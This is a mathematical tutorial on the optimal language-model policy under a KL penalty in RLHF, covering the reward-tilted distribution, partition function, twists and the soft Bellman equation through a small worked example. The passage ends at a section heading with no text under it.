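# The optimal language model policy under a KL penalty: the base model reweighted by future value

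## Language models, response rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback and several related methods for tuning language models address the same mathematical problem. A developer has a model that writes fluent text and a function that scores its responses, and wants a new model that scores higher on average but stays close to the old one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. The problem has an exact solution, which reweights the old model's responses by an exponential function of their reward. Generating text from this solution is much harder than writing down its one-line formula.

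### A distribution over tokens and over responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens generated so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end token. A prefix is the sequence of tokens generated up to some point, and a continuation is a sequence of tokens that completes it, including the end token.

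The probability of a whole response is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way. For a response y with tokens y₁, …, yₙ, where yₙ is the end token,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here a policy is a language model and its actions are tokens.

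Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, instead define a language model as a distribution over complete strings and derive the next-token probabilities from it. The prefix probability of a text is the total probability of all complete strings that begin with it. The probability of a next token is the prefix probability of the text with that token added, divided by the prefix probability of the text without it. As long as generation always ends, the string distribution and the next-token probabilities contain the same information, so a change to the probabilities of whole responses determines the change to the token probabilities.

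We can see this in a model small enough to work out by hand. Given some prompt, the model's first token is A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. The response ends after A, but B is followed by a second token, which is C with probability 0.4 or D with probability 0.6, and then the response ends. There are three possible responses: A with probability 0.7, BC with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and BD with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. We can also recover the token probabilities from the response probabilities. The prefix B has probability 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.3, so the probability of C after B is 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4.

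The base model, π_ref, supplies these probabilities before tuning starts, and it stays fixed while the policy changes. Despite its name, the base model in this kind of tuning is usually one that developers have already trained on example answers to instructions, according to Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

### Rewards for finished responses

A sequence-level reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to a finished response y to the prompt x, and it is not defined for partial responses.

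In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model, the reward model, which developers train on comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent. Zhao points out that this leaves the zero of the scale undetermined, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities. A reward of 0.6 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

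For mathematics problems or code, a program can often check the answer instead. The reward is then 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses this case. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses a single objective for both settings, since only the source of r differs between them. The reward does not have to measure quality. In one set of experiments, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the logarithm of a response's length divided by 1,024 tokens, which is not defined until the response has ended.

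In the small example, response A has a reward of 0.6, BC has a reward of 1 and BD has a reward of 0. A could represent a cautious answer that is always partly useful, and B the start of a bolder attempt that usually fails.

| Response | Base-model probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| BC | 0.12 | 1 |
| BD | 0.18 | 0 |

The base model's expected reward is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.54.

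### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a policy π from the base model, for a given prompt, is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

with the sum running over all responses y and the logarithm taken to base e. In words: draw responses from the policy, note for each one how much more likely the policy makes it than the base model does, on a log scale, and average.

At the first token of the example, the base model gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3. If a policy makes the two equally likely, the term for A in the KL divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.7) = −0.168 and the term for B is 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.255, so the sum is 0.087. Single terms can be negative, as the one for A is, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

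Swapping the two distributions gives 0.082 instead of 0.087, so KL divergence is not a true distance. With the policy first, the divergence is large when the policy puts a lot of probability where the base model puts little. Moving all the probability onto A gives a divergence of log(1 / 0.7) = 0.357, while moving it all onto B, the less likely token, gives log(1 / 0.3) = 1.204. The divergence would be infinite if the policy gave any probability to a response that the base model could never produce. Neural language models rarely assign exactly zero probability to anything, though Zhao notes that the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small.

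The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the base model's is a sum with one term for each token. Suppose a policy keeps the base model's probabilities for the first token but always follows B with C, which the base model does with probability 0.4. The log ratio is 0 for the 70 percent of responses that consist of A and log(1 / 0.4) = 0.916 for the other 30 percent, so the KL divergence is 0.3 × 0.916 = 0.275.

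Summing over all responses is infeasible for a real model, so the usual approach is to estimate the divergence from samples, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes. The simplest version generates responses from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under the policy and the base model, and averages the differences.

### The objective

The developer's problem is to find the policy that maximizes

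J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets the price of leaving the base model. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. A small β lets it go far in pursuit of reward, and at β = 0 the base model drops out of the objective altogether.

In the example β is 0.2. Four policies that need no optimization to write down already show the trade:

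| Policy | Expected reward | KL | J at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54 | 0 | 0.540 |
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.357 | 0.529 |
| Always BC | 1.00 | 2.120 | 0.576 |
| First token as in the base model, C always after B | 0.72 | 0.275 | 0.665 |

Always answering A raises the reward by 0.06 but incurs a penalty of 0.071, so it is worse than not tuning at all. Always answering BC earns the largest possible reward, but after the penalty it is only slightly better than the base model, and at β = 0.22 it would be worse. The policy in the last row is the best of the four, though still not optimal. It earns much less reward than always answering BC but scores much higher after the penalty, because it moves probability only where that raises the reward a lot.

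Dymetman traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and to Ziegler and colleagues, who adopted it for tuning language models in 2019. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, describes the 2019 method as a feedback controller that raised β when the measured KL divergence was above a chosen target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent at each update. Developers who keep the penalty now mostly use a small constant β. For instance, the open-source training code open-instruct sets it to 0.05.

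There are two reasons for including the penalty. The first is that maximizing expected reward alone can remove variety from the policy's responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that if a single response has the highest reward, the reward-maximizing policy puts all its probability on that response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Dymetman shows that with a checker that returns only 0 or 1, a policy that always repeats one correct answer earns the same expected reward as one that keeps all the base model's variety among correct answers. The second reason is that learned reward models contain errors. Raters have compared only certain kinds of response, so a policy far from the base model can produce text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *A Comedy of Estimators* adds that the policy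 may lose language abilities it had before. The penalty helps prevent all these problems, although Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 now train without it.

### Other symbols for β

Papers use different symbols for the KL coefficient. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses λ. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses α, and uses β for a different quantity that varies with the prefix. Other papers use τ or η.

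Some papers invert the coefficient. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so a large β there gives reward more weight relative to the penalty. Mudgal and colleagues multiply the reward by λ and leave the penalty without a coefficient, so their λ corresponds to 1/β, and the example's β of 0.2 becomes a λ of 5. If the best policy turns into the base model as a paper's symbol goes to zero, that symbol stands for the inverse of the β in the objective above. From here on, β always multiplies the penalty.

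### One reward at the end, many choices before it

The objective concerns whole responses, but a language model produces them token by token. Mudgal and colleagues assign a reward of zero to each token before the end token, and r(x, y) to the end token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common training setup, in which the reward model's score arrives at the end of the completion while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. So at each step we can compute the penalty for departing from the base model, but not the benefit.

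At the first token of the example, the base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and the reward function has not yet scored either token. Choosing well requires a value for each token that reflects the rewards it may lead to. A's value is easy to find because A always earns 0.6. B's value is harder to find because it depends on how the policy continues. The base model's continuations of B earn only 0.4 on average, but the best response begins with B, and the tuned policy can continue differently from the base model. If it favours C after B, then B is worth more than 0.4, but favouring C adds a KL penalty that B's value must also take into account.

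If there are only three possible responses, we can work out the answer by listing every continuation. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prefix has about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of just twenty tokens, and the reward function can score each one only once it is complete.

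## Deriving the best distribution over whole responses

The policy that maximizes J for a given prompt is the tilted distribution, π*. To get it, multiply the base model's probability of each response by exp(r/β), and then divide by a constant so that the results sum to 1. The prompt stays fixed in what follows, so we can leave x out of the formulas:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

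The constant Z, called the partition function, is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the base model. Each prompt has its own Z. Developers tune on many prompts at once, but choosing the distribution for one prompt doesn't restrict the choice for any other, so we can solve for each prompt separately.

In the example, with β = 0.2, the calculation takes three rows:

| Response | Base-model probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Probability under π* |
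|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 20.09 | 14.06 | 0.439 |
| BC | 0.12 | 1 | 148.41 | 17.81 | 0.556 |
| BD | 0.18 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

The products sum to Z = 32.05, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 0.54 to 0.819, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.627. J is 0.693, compared with 0.665 for the best of the four simple policies.

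### The proof

Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The objective, written as a single sum over responses, is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × { r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] }

Now replace r(y) with the expression above:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × { β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] }

The two terms in π_ref(y) cancel. The term β log Z is the same for every response and the probabilities π(y) sum to 1, so it comes out of the sum:

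J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)]

The remaining sum is a KL divergence, this time from π* instead of from the base model:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The maximum score is therefore β log Z, and π* is the only policy that reaches it. In the example, the maximum is 0.2 × log 32.05 = 0.693, which matches the value we got from the reward and the penalty.

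The proof relies on the KL divergence never being negative, which follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. We set t = π*(y)/π(y), multiply both sides by π(y) and sum over the responses that π can produce. The left side becomes −KL(π ‖ π*). The right side becomes the total probability that π* gives to those responses, minus 1, which is at most zero.

This proof starts from the answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches it without knowing it in advance, using a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

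r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

so log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, which is the tilted distribution again. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, add that the objective is strictly concave, so it cannot have a second maximum.

The derivative also explains why the solution has this form. At the optimum, r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every response, so moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. In the example, the value is 0.693 for A, BC and BD. For the policy that keeps the base model's first token and always follows B with C, it is 0.6 for A and 0.817 for BC, so moving probability from A to BC would improve that policy. Giving BD some probability would also improve it, even though BD's reward is zero, because the logarithm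 falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Adding a small enough amount of probability to a response that had none therefore always improves the objective.

### The Gibbs variational principle

The result is an instance of the Gibbs variational principle. The principle is that, for a function f of the responses, the largest value of E_π[f] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) over all distributions π equals the logarithm of the base model's average of exp(f). Setting f = r/β and multiplying by β gives the maximum above.

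The name comes from statistical mechanics. In 1902 J. Willard Gibbs chose a distribution over the states of a physical system by minimizing the average log-probability, subject to constraints such as a given average energy. If we treat minus the reward as energy and β as temperature, π* has the form of a Boltzmann distribution, in which low-energy states are the most likely. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) points out that probability theorists know the principle as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. They use it to study very unlikely events.

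According to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered these results independently. One example is the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Soft Policy Optimization* that they had not found it in the literature on this kind of reinforcement learning, but the 2017 paper contains an equivalent equation.

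Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the form of the optimum follows from the objective, not from the training algorithm. The choice of algorithm, such as PPO, GRPO or DPO, affects only how close the trained model gets to that optimum.

The proof requires Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is if there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper limit. Otherwise, Z can be infinite. For example, suppose the reward is 1 per token and the base model ends its response with probability 0.1 after each token. Every extra token multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the weight by exp(1/β). For β below about 9.49, the product of these factors is greater than 1, so Z is infinite and J has no maximum, because a policy can always score higher by writing longer responses. Capping the response length makes Z finite.

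### How far a policy falls short

Since β log Z is the best attainable score, the identity gives the shortfall of every other policy. It is exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). We can check this on the policies from the example:

| Policy | J | Shortfall | KL(π ‖ π*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.153 | 0.767 |
| Always A | 0.529 | 0.165 | 0.824 |
| Always BC | 0.576 | 0.118 | 0.588 |
| First token as in the base model, C always after B | 0.665 | 0.028 | 0.142 |
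| π* | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Each shortfall is 0.2 times the divergence in the last column. For a fixed β, ranking policies by J is therefore the same as ranking them by closeness to π*, so the shortfall is a natural test of a tuned model.

The policy is the first argument of this divergence, so a policy loses much less by omitting a response that π* rarely produces than by producing it too often. For example, π* gives BD a probability of only 0.006. A policy that never generates BD and otherwise keeps the proportions of π* loses 0.001, while one that always generates BD loses 1.036.

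### What tilting changes and what it preserves

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

In the base model, A is 5.83 times as likely as BC. A's reward is 0.4 lower, which multiplies this ratio by exp(−2) = 0.135, so under π* A is 0.79 times as likely as BC.

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their ratio is the same as in the base model. With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the optimal policy therefore keeps all of the base model's correct answers in the same relative proportions. If 99 percent of the base model's correct solutions to a problem use the same method, then 99 percent of the optimal policy's correct solutions use it too.

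Only differences between rewards appear in the ratio, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves π* unchanged. The constant raises β log Z and the score of every policy by the same amount, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. This invariance is convenient for reward models trained on comparisons, which leave the zero of the scale undetermined. Multiplying the rewards by a constant does change π*. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β.

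A response with zero probability under the base model has zero probability under π*, however high its reward. Exact zeros are rare in neural language models, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect, because tilting can multiply a response's probability by at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 148 at β = 0.2 and about 485 million at β = 0.05, the setting in open-instruct. Even with the larger limit, a correct solution with a base-model probability of one in a trillion would have a probability of at most 0.0005 under π*.

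### The effect of β

The same three responses give a different optimum for each value of β:

| β | A | BC | BD | Expected reward | KL from base model | Best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.131 | 0.161 | 0.556 | 0.002 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 0.716 | 0.183 | 0.101 | 0.613 | 0.035 | 0.578 |
| 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.262 | 0.053 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 0.439 | 0.556 | 0.006 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
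| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.961 | 1.632 | 0.798 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 2.103 | 0.894 |

As β grows, every exponential factor approaches 1, so π* approaches the base model. The best score β log Z approaches the base model's average reward, here 0.54, because exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β when β is large. As β shrinks towards zero, the responses with the highest reward dominate Z, and β log Z approaches that reward, here 1. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues describe β log Z as moving between the average and the maximum.

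Making β very small differs from removing the penalty. Without a penalty, a policy that always repeats one top-scoring response is optimal. For any positive β, however small, the optimum is unique, and the top-scoring responses keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the base model.

To see what happens between the two limits, write η for 1/β and differentiate log Z with respect to η:

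d(log Z)/dη = Σ π_ref(y) × r(y) × exp(η r(y)) / Z = E*[r]

where E* is the average under π*. So the first derivative of log Z is the optimum's expected reward. Differentiating again gives

d²(log Z)/dη² = E*[r²] − (E*[r])²

which is the variance of the reward under π*. At β = 0.2 the first derivative is 0.819 and the second is 0.043. A variance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the optimum's expected reward, and it raises it unless all the responses that the base model can produce have the same reward.

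As β decreases, the probability of a single response can rise and then fall. The derivative of log π*(y) with respect to η is r(y) − E*[r], so a response gains probability only while its reward is above the average reward under π*. In the table, the probability of A rises from 0.700 under the base model to 0.716 and then falls almost to zero, because its reward of 0.6 is above the average only until β decreases to about 1.2.

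Cohen, Samanta and colleagues derive the matching result for the penalty. As η increases, the KL divergence from the base model grows at a rate of η times the variance, while the expected reward grows at a rate equal to the variance. Each small gain in expected reward therefore increases the KL by 1/β times as much. At β = 0.2, raising the expected reward by another 0.01 adds about 0.05 to the divergence. The coefficient β is otherwise hard to interpret, but this result shows that it is the smallest gain in reward that justifies one more unit of KL at the optimum.

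They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum's expected reward exceeds the base model's by at least (V/R) × (1 − exp(−R/β)), where V is the variance of the reward under the base model. In the example, V is 0.080, so the formula guarantees a gain of 0.080, well below the actual gain of 0.279. The formula links the guaranteed gain to how much reward varies among the base model's responses. If the responses to a prompt all earn the same reward, V is zero and so is the gain.

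Dymetman shows that π* has the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all policies with the same expected reward. A policy with equal reward and a smaller divergence would have a higher J, which is impossible because π* maximizes J. In the example, any policy with an expected reward of 0.819 has a divergence of at least 0.627.

### Hard constraints

To rule out certain responses and change nothing else, a developer can set the reward to 0 for acceptable responses and minus infinity for unacceptable ones. For every positive β, exp(r/β) is then 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the others, so β does not affect π*. The partition function is the base model's probability of producing an acceptable response, and π* is the base model's distribution conditioned on the response being acceptable.

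Suppose BD is unacceptable and the other two responses are acceptable. Then Z is 0.82, and π* gives A a probability of 0.70 / 0.82 = 0.854 and BC a probability of 0.12 / 0.82 = 0.146. The KL divergence from the base model is log(1 / 0.82) = 0.198, and no policy that satisfies the constraint has a smaller one. If the base model never produces an acceptable response, Z is zero and there is no optimum.

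Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but can otherwise behave normally. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues used the same kind of reward for mathematics problems, with 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for an incorrect one, so they did not have to choose β.

Rewarding correct answers with 1 and incorrect ones with 0 is a softer version of conditioning on correctness. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is 148 at β = 0.2. If the base model is right 12 percent of the time, the optimal policy is right 95 percent of the time, but if the base model is right 0.1 percent of the time, the optimal policy is right only 13 percent of the time. Conditioning would give 100 percent in both cases. Whether a small β is close enough to a hard constraint depends on how often the base model already succeeds.

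The shortfall also has a simple form with this kind of reward. If training changes how often the policy is correct but not the proportions among correct answers or among incorrect answers, KL(π ‖ π*) depends only on the policy's current accuracy and the optimum's accuracy. Tan and Hong obtain this result for natural gradient flow, an idealized training method. With a base accuracy of 12 percent and β = 0.2, a policy that has reached 50 percent accuracy still has a shortfall of 0.172.

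### Why the formula is not yet a way to generate text

For any finished response we can compute π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), and for any two we can compute the ratio of their probabilities under π*. But computing the probability of a single response requires Z, a sum over every response the base model could produce. Even if we knew Z, we would still need a way to sample from an enormous set of responses with the right probabilities.

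One method samples exactly from π* without computing Z. The method is to generate a response from the base model, keep it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), and otherwise discard it and try again. In the example, this takes 4.6 attempts on average. With a hard constraint, the method discards only unacceptable responses, so if the base model produces an acceptable one once in a million attempts, each kept response takes a million attempts on average.

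Korbak and colleagues recommend treating choosing a target distribution and sampling from it as separate problems, since either can go wrong without the other. They also point out that a given neural network may not be able to represent π*. The proof compares all possible distributions over responses, including some that training cannot reach.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the reward r(y) = log π_ref(y), which needs no rater or checker. With this reward, π* is proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. They describe exact sampling from this target as intractable at scale. Applying the power to each token's probabilities instead gives a different distribution. With β = 1 the power is 2, and squaring the probabilities of the three whole responses in the example gives A a probability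 of 0.913. Squaring the first-token probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, gives A only 0.845. The correct probability of A depends on how the probability after B divides between C and D, which can't be determined from the first-token probabilities.

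## Turning the response-level optimum into next-token probabilities

To generate text from π*, we need its next-token probabilities. As with any distribution over responses, they follow from its prefix probabilities. The probability of a prefix s under π* is the sum over every response that begins with s:

π*(s) = (1/Z) × Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The base model's probability of each of these responses is π_ref(s) times the probability of its continuation given s. The factor π_ref(s) is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations of s. This average is the twist, ψ(s), and the formula becomes

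π*(s) = π_ref(s) × ψ(s) / Z

The name "twist" comes from twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a family of sampling algorithms that Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) adapted to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The twist of the empty prefix is Z, because every response continues it. The twist of a finished response y is exp(r(y)/β), because there are no continuations left to average over.

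To get the probability of a next token a, we divide the prefix probability of sa, which is s with a added, by the prefix probability of s. Z cancels:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × ψ(sa) / ψ(s)

In the example, ψ(A) is exp(0.6/0.2) = 20.09. B has two continuations, so ψ(B) is 0.4 × 148.41 + 0.6 × 1 = 59.97.

| Prefix | Next token | Base-model probability | Twist after the token | Probability under π* |
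|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | A | 0.70 | 20.09 | 0.439 |
| (empty) | B | 0.30 | 59.97 | 0.561 |
| B | C | 0.40 | 148.41 | 0.990 |
| B | D | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.561, even though most of the base model's continuations of B earn nothing.

The same rule explains why squaring the first-token probabilities failed to reproduce the squared response distribution. There the reward was log π_ref(y) and β was 1, so exp(r/β) is π_ref(y). The twist is 0.7 after A and 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.156 after B. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.49 for A and 0.0468 for B, so A's share of the total is 0.913, which is correct. Squaring the token probabilities multiplies B's base probability by 0.3 instead of 0.156, which makes B too likely.

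### The correction to the logits

A neural language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Multiplying a token's probability by ψ(sa) before this division is the same as adding log ψ(sa) to its logit. Softmax then performs the division by ψ(s), which is the same for every token. The ideal correction to each logit is therefore log ψ(sa), plus any constant that is the same for every next token.

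At the first token of the example, the correction is 3 for A and 4.094 for B. Only the difference, 1.094, affects the probabilities. The base model's log odds of B against A are log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. Adding 1.094 gives 0.246, so the optimal policy chooses B with probability 0.561.

The correction usually depends on the prefix. C is valuable after B but might be useless or harmful elsewhere in a longer text. Cohen and colleagues studied adding one fixed vector to the logits at every step, which ignores this dependence. Some commercial interfaces allow this without giving users access to the model's weights. A fixed vector can produce π* exactly when log ψ(sa) is the sum of a term that depends only on the token and a term that depends only on the prefix.

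If this holds only approximately, their guaranteed gain in expected reward shrinks by R × ε × √(T/8), where R is the range of the reward, T is the response length in tokens, and ε bounds the error in the correction, measured as a Euclidean distance across the vocabulary. With R = 1 and T = 1,000, the reduction is about 11ε, so a guaranteed gain of 0.08 disappears once ε reaches about 0.007. In their experiments, a fixed vector did improve on the base model on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but for long responses the theory guarantees an improvement only if the error is tiny. They consider the method particularly suitable for shortening answers, because tokens that lead towards an ending can be useful after many different prefixes.

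### Why token-by-token sampling is exact

If we sample each token from the rule above, the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For BC this is

(0.3 × 59.97 / 32.05) × (0.4 × 148.41 / 59.97) = 0.12 × 148.41 / 32.05 = 0.556

The twist of B appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. In a longer response, every intermediate twist cancels in the same way. Only the last twist, exp(r(y)/β), and the first, Z, remain, so the product is π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

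This holds only if we sample from the probabilities as they are. Picking the most likely token at each step would always produce BC, which has a J of 0.576 instead of 0.693.

A second proof uses the chain rule of KL divergence, and it also shows where an imperfect policy loses its score. The log ratio between two policies' probabilities of a response is a sum of log ratios for its tokens. If we average each token's term over the possible next tokens at a prefix, we get the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions there. The total is therefore

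KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(s) × KL(π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s))

where the sum runs over unfinished prefixes and π(s) is the probability that the policy reaches s. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if the policy has the same next-token probabilities as π* at every prefix it reaches. Following the rule at each step therefore gives π*.

We can now divide the shortfalls from the previous section between the first and second tokens:

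| Policy | KL at the first token | KL at the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.139 | 0.628 | 0.767 |
| First token as in the base model, C always after B | 0.139 | 0.003 | 0.142 |

The base model loses most of its score after B, where it usually chooses D. The second policy is nearly optimal after B, so almost all its shortfall comes from choosing B too rarely.

The weights π(s) complicate training because changing the first token's probabilities also changes how often the policy reaches each later prefix. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies the same chain rule to the divergence from the base model, whose gradient includes an extra term for this effect. Sample estimates of that term can be very noisy, so the paper replaces the KL penalty with an approximation that is easier to compute.

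### Computing the twist backwards

We can average over continuations in two stages, first over everything that follows a particular next token and then over the next token itself. This gives a recursion:

ψ(s) = Σ π_ref(a | s) × ψ(sa)

We can compute ψ by working back one token at a time from finished responses, where ψ is exp(r/β), to the empty prefix, where ψ is Z. In the example, the twists of BC and BD give ψ(B) = 59.97, so Z = 0.7 × 20.09 + 0.3 × 59.97 = 32.05.

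When we sample from the base model, the twist rises after some tokens and falls after others, but its average change is zero, which makes it a martingale. Here it starts at 32.05, and the first token lowers it to 20.09 with probability 0.7 or raises it to 59.97 with probability 0.3. Under π*, the twist rises to 42.47 on average after the first token, because π* gives tokens that raise the twist more probability than the base model does.

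The averaging property also makes the next-token probabilities add up to 1. Their sum is Σ π_ref(a | s) × ψ(sa) divided by ψ(s), and the recursion makes the numerator equal to ψ(s). For any positive function h with the same averaging property under the base model, multiplying each of the base model's next-token probabilities by h(sa)/h(s) gives a valid policy. The intermediate values cancel as before, so the result is the base model with each finished response reweighted in proportion to h(y). This construction is called Doob's h-transform. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* uses it to treat language models and diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, as two cases of one problem. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it as a common framework for comparing methods that change how a trained model generates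 samples.

An approximation to ψ usually doesn't satisfy the recursion, so the reweighted probabilities don't sum to 1. Rescaling them at each step gives a valid policy, but its distribution over whole responses generally differs from π*.

### The soft Bellman equation

The soft value of a prefix is V(s) = β log ψ(s), which puts the twist on the same scale as the reward. For a finished response it is just the reward. In the example, V is 0.60 after A and 0.2 × log 59.97 = 0.819 after B. For the empty prefix it is 0.693, the best attainable J. (The optimum's expected reward is also 0.819, but this is a coincidence of rounding.)

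Cohen and colleagues use "soft value" for ψ itself, while *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* uses it for log ψ, without the factor β.

Taking the logarithm of the recursion for ψ gives

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) × exp(V(sa)/β)

and the next-token rule becomes

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

So a token gains probability if it leads to a prefix with a higher soft value than the current prefix. Choosing B raises the soft value from 0.693 to 0.819, which multiplies B's probability by 1.87. Choosing A lowers the soft value to 0.60, which multiplies A's probability by 0.63.

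The first of these equations is the soft Bellman equation. Without the KL penalty, the Bellman equation would be V(s) = max V(sa), because an optimal policy would always move to the best next prefix. The soft version replaces the maximum with β times the log of an average of exponentials. Like β log Z, it moves from an average towards a maximum as β decreases.

V(s) is the highest value of expected reward minus β × KL that any policy can achieve from s onward. This follows from the Gibbs variational principle, because choosing how to continue s is the same optimization problem as before, with the base model's continuations of s in place of its full responses. After B, the optimal policy chooses C with probability 0.990, so its expected reward is 0.990. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.856, which gives a KL penalty of 0.171. The difference is 0.819, about twice the base model's average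 reward of 0.4 after B.

B's soft value rises as β falls. At β = 1, V(B) is 0.523, below A's value of 0.6, so the optimal policy chooses B less often than the base model does. V(B) is 0.634 at β = 0.5 and 0.954 at β = 0.05. The optimal policy chooses B more often than the base model does only when β is below about 0.6. If we ranked the two tokens by mean value instead, A would rank higher at every β.

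Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Q♯* that V(s) depends only on the distribution of rewards among the base model's continuations of s. After B, the reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This is enough to compute V(B) for any β without working out what the optimal policy would do next.

This is unusual in problems with a sequence of choices. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, give the example of a maze, where the value of turning left now depends on which way you turn at later junctions. The ordinary Bellman equation accounts for those later choices by taking a maximum at every step. With a KL penalty, the recursion for ψ contains only averages under the base model, and those averages already account for the optimal policy's later choices.

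### Origins in control theory

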